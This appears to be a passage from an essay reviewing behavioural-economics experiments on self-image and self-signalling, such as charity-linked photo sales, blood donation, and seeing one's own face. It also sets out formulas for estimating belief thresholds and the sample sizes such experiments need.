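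The cold-water experiment described earlier, from *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984), is an especially clean example because its two groups, drawn from 38 undergraduates, differed only in what they had been told a change in tolerance meant. If the exercise itself had caused the shift, both groups' tolerance would have changed in the same direction. Instead, each group's tolerance changed in the direction it had been told was good news.

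The philosopher Alfred Mele argues that this doesn't require intending to deceive oneself, since a wish for good health could cause people both to shift their tolerance and to believe they hadn't. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that whatever shifted the tolerance must have registered the natural level as well as the false one. They disagree about how the mind is organised, but on either account people chose an act for what it would reveal about them.

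Luca Henkel and Christian Zimpelmann (2025) applied the same idea to investing. Their subjects chose between stocks and a safe asset after learning how much ten stockholders and ten other people had given to charity. The researchers drew these people at random, so some subjects saw generous stockholders and others saw stingy ones. The less the stockholders gave compared with the others, the less likely subjects were to choose stocks, although the returns were the same. In a disguised follow-up, the information still affected subjects' attitudes to stocks.

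In the river experiment, researchers could show each woman how much ten signers and ten refusers had given to river charities. They would also have to measure her belief in the claim again, because she might think generous people know more about which companies are honest. If so, learning that the signers were generous would make the claim more credible to her as well as making the signature more flattering.

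In Schneider's experiment, participants took a test that is supposed to reveal unconscious racism and saw their results. They were then willing to pay less for a product if they learned that right-wing extremists had chosen it. The experiment was double-blind, so participants weren't trying to avoid looking like extremists to others. But they might have wanted to avoid resembling people they disliked, even if they had no doubts about their own character.

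Field experiments on this question are rarer. Sebastian Tonke (2025) varied the wording of appeals to people who owed money for public utilities. Some appeals said that responsible citizens pay. Bénabou and Henkel report that these appeals made recipients see themselves as more responsible, while a neutral appeal didn't. Payments rose during the three months of the appeals and stayed higher for the next eight months. But a utility has records of who has paid, so some customers may have cared about how they looked to the utility.

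### Evidence from photos, cinema tickets and blood

Market experiments offer larger samples and more ordinary decisions, but changing the price or payment usually affects more than what the choice reveals about the person making it. In a second experiment by Gneezy and colleagues, theme park visitors could pay whatever they wanted for a photo of themselves on a ride. On some days, half the payment went to a charity for sick people.

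| | Riders | Bought a photo | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay what you want | 28,263 | 8.39% | $0.92 |
| Pay what you want, half to charity | 25,968 | 4.49% | $5.33 |

Adding the charity almost halved the number of buyers, although people could still pay as little as before. If supporting charity gave people a fixed warm glow, more of them should have bought. Gneezy and colleagues argue that people went without a photo rather than feel cheap. Showing the payment to others in the queue made no significant difference, which fits the self-image explanation. However, the cashier could see the payment in every version, so people may also have cared what the cashier thought.

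The researchers also sold photos to passengers on a tour boat, testing each type of pricing on 20 cruises. At the normal price of $15, 23 per cent of passengers bought one. At $5, 64 per cent did. When passengers could name their own price, including $5, only 55 per cent bought one. With a low fixed price, customers don't have to decide whether they are being fair. They also don't have to make the effort of choosing a price, which could explain some of the difference.

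A person who can choose how much to give may therefore avoid a good cause to protect her self-image. Refusing the free signature wouldn't protect it, because a signature can't be embarrassingly small.

In *Self-Signaling and Prosocial Behavior*, Dubé, Luo and Fang randomly varied both the price of a product and the size of the donation that came with it. They offered cinema tickets to mobile phone users by text message, according to an earlier summary, *Self-Signaling and Pro-Social Behavior* (Dubé, Fang and Luo, 2015). When the donation was large, a bigger discount reduced sales in some price ranges. Customers offered both a large donation and a large discount also gave lower ratings for "feeling good about themselves".

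The usual effects of a discount and a fixed warm glow would both increase sales. In the self-signalling explanation, a discount weakens customers' own evidence that they bought the ticket to help the charity. The researchers fitted a model that included this inference, and Chicago Booth's *Pairing Donations and Discounts Can Backfire* reports that they could reject the version without self-signalling. Other models that allowed a discount to reduce sales fitted the data less well.

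This is stronger evidence than a difference in sales alone, because the model has to fit the whole pattern of prices and donations. But a large discount could also make customers doubt that the company would donate so much, and that doubt might make them feel less good about themselves too. Asking customers how likely they thought the charity was to receive the money would help to separate the two explanations.

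The blood-donor experiment mentioned earlier gives weaker support than its best-known numbers suggest. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, Mellström and Johannesson offered 262 Swedish students a health examination to become blood donors. Without payment, 43 per cent agreed, compared with 33 per cent when offered about $7 and 44 per cent when they could also choose to give the money to charity. None of these differences was statistically significant.

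The significant results described earlier were for the 153 women alone. Among men, about a third agreed in every group. Mellström and Johannesson had no prior hypothesis about gender and didn't design the experiment to test for gender differences. When they controlled for each woman's faculty, the effect of payment was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

The students also made their choices in front of one another. Those who refused left the room, while those who agreed stayed to complete a health form and took a bus to the hospital. The results could therefore reflect concern for social image, and Mellström and Johannesson interpret the gender difference as a sign that women care more about social esteem.

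In *Blood donations and incentives*, Goette and Stutzer (2008) later tested rewards on more than 10,000 previous donors. Lottery tickets increased donations, especially among less motivated donors, while a free cholesterol test had no clear effect. A reward therefore needn't reduce giving overall, but it could still affect self-image. The tickets may have attracted more people than any harm to self-image put off, and previous donors already had evidence that they were the kind of people who give blood.

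### Changing attention and memory

Another approach is to make people pay more attention to themselves without changing what the choice means. This should raise μ, the weight on self-image, and lower the threshold for good deeds. Greater self-attention shouldn't affect a fixed warm glow.

Falk (2017), in *Facing Yourself*, offered 287 students €8 each to let another person receive a painful but harmless electric shock. The students decided alone in a curtained cubicle. Of those who saw a live video of their own face on the screen, 54 per cent took the money and allowed the shock, compared with 72 per cent of those who saw no video and 68 per cent of those who saw a silent newsreader.

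The newsreader helps rule out distraction and the feeling that a pair of eyes is watching. A student might still have worried that the camera was recording, despite assurances that it wasn't. The published version, *Facing yourself* (Falk, 2021), adds a condition in which people saw themselves in a mirror. Bénabou and Henkel report that the mirror also reduced selfish choices, so a camera isn't necessary for the effect.

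Falk also paid students €2 for correctly estimating how painful other people had found the shock. The students' estimates were unrelated to whether they chose to inflict it. He suggests that students who chose the shock may have adjusted their beliefs to suit themselves. This is possible but not an obvious explanation, because their estimates would then have been lower than the other students', and so related to their choices.

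The effect of seeing one's own face did not appear in a study of lying. Bašić and Quercia (2020), in *The Influence of Self and Social Image Concerns on Lying*, used the same kind of video while students rolled a die in private and reported the result for money. Honest reports would average 3.5. Students who saw themselves reported an average of 4.62, and those who saw a newsreader reported 4.70, a difference well within chance. As intended, the video did make students write slightly more about themselves in a sentence-completion task.

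When another student watched participants and their screens, but not the die, the average report fell to 4.34. In a second experiment, people on a video call with the experimenter lied less if they saw the experimenter on the screen than if they saw themselves. Bašić and Quercia conclude that social image has more potential than self-image to reduce lying. However, the first experiment isn't precise enough to rule out that seeing one's own face reduced the average report by as much as 0.4, about the same as the effect of the observer.

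Subtler reminders have an even weaker record. In 2011 Christopher Bryan and colleagues found that asking people about "being a voter" led to higher turnout than asking them about "voting". *Forecasted vs. Actual Generosity in Image-Concern Interventions* cites two later experiments by Alan Gerber and colleagues, published in 2016 and 2023, in which such wording didn't affect voting. A null result like this can mean that people don't care about their self-image, or that the wording didn't make them think about it. Experimenters therefore need to check whether attention or self-perception changed, as Bašić and Quercia did.

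Experiments on memory can test more directly the theory that people act to leave evidence for their later selves. Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment in which people could pay towards each of 20 projects, knowing each project's chance of success. Two weeks later, they decided how much they would pay to continue each one. Some were reminded only of what they had already paid, while others were also reminded of the chances of success.

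People who would see only their earlier costs paid them more often and paid more, especially for the most promising projects. They seem to have used the costs to tell themselves later which projects were worth continuing. People who would get the full information had no need to do this. A similar experiment on the river petition could promise one group that they would be reminded a year later whether they had signed. It could promise another group the same reminder and a record of how strongly they had felt at the time. If self-signalling depends on forgetting, the promise of a reminder should lower the threshold for signing, and the added promise of a record should raise it again.

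### Which studies measure a threshold

None of the self-image experiments above measures the lowest probability at which someone will back a moral claim. The experiment by Mijović-Prelec and Prelec comes closest, because its model contains a belief threshold below one half and its subjects behaved as the model predicts. But the researchers didn't measure the probability behind each classification. Each subject's original answer shows only which sex the subject thought more likely, and the confidence ratings used a scale from 1 to 5. The experiment also involved the hope of winning a bonus rather than the wish to be a caring person.

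The tuberculosis studies estimate thresholds in probabilities, but they don't isolate self-image. Dubé, Luo and Fang estimate the value of self-image in purchases, but they don't convert it into a change in the belief a customer needs before buying. The experiments with electric shocks, stocks, photos and cold water show that people respond to attention or to what an act reveals, but not how much less evidence people would require before backing a doubtful claim.

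Even a direct comparison of self-image with social image may be hard to apply to support for a cause. Nicolas Bottan and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to choose between hypothetical situations that differed in their relative income and in how rich others thought they were. In the study's preferred estimates, self-image was worth at most 19 per cent as much as social image. Bénabou and Henkel think the design may underestimate the value of self-image. Feeling rich is also very different from feeling caring, so the result may not hold for causes.

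### Estimating the payoff

One threshold isn't enough to calculate s, because a woman may have a low threshold simply because she minds ignoring a real clean-up more than backing a sham. The experimenter needs her threshold both when signing reveals something about her, b₁, and when it reveals nothing, b₀. If signing is free and her losses are the same in both cases, then

s/F = 1 − b₁/b₀

where F is the loss from backing a false claim. Suppose that b₀ is 0.60 and b₁ is 0.42. The self-image payoff is 0.3 in units of F. Using the second threshold alone and assuming equal losses would give only 0.16. The evidence equivalent K is the odds at b₀ divided by the odds at b₁, or about 2.1.

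It is safer to keep the river claim in the comparison case and change only what signing reveals. An experimenter might instead use a claim with no moral content, such as that the company repainted its warehouse. Bénabou and Henkel recommend such placebo conditions partly because confused or inattentive people should make the same mistakes in both conditions. But people may mind a false claim about paint less than a sham clean-up. Suppose that both losses are 1 for the warehouse, while for the river F is 1.5, M is 1 and s is 0.4. The thresholds are then 0.50 and 0.44, so the formula gives 0.12 instead of the correct 0.27.

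With many participants, a researcher can instead estimate how the odds of signing depend on belief. In a logistic regression, let γ be the effect of the log odds that the claim is true, and let δ be the effect of making the signature revealing. Then

log K = δ/γ

If γ is 1.5 and δ is 0.6, K is 1.49. With equal losses, s = (K−1)/(K+1), or about 0.20.

Errors in measuring beliefs can make the payoff look larger than it is. If half of the variation in reported log odds is random error, the estimate of γ falls by half relative to δ. K then appears to be 2.2 and s appears to be 0.38, nearly twice its true value. This is another reason to give participants a known probability instead of using the beliefs they report.

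Detecting a small payoff also requires a large experiment. If s is 0.1 and γ is 1.5, making the signature revealing raises the share who sign by only about 7 or 8 percentage points when about half would sign anyway. An experiment with one choice per person needs roughly 700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this increase. Groups of about 95, like Falk's, would have the same chance only if the difference were around 20 points. Asking each person about several known probabilities would reduce the number of people needed and give a threshold for each individual. But it could change what each choice reveals, since people who see the whole list may judge themselves by the threshold they choose.
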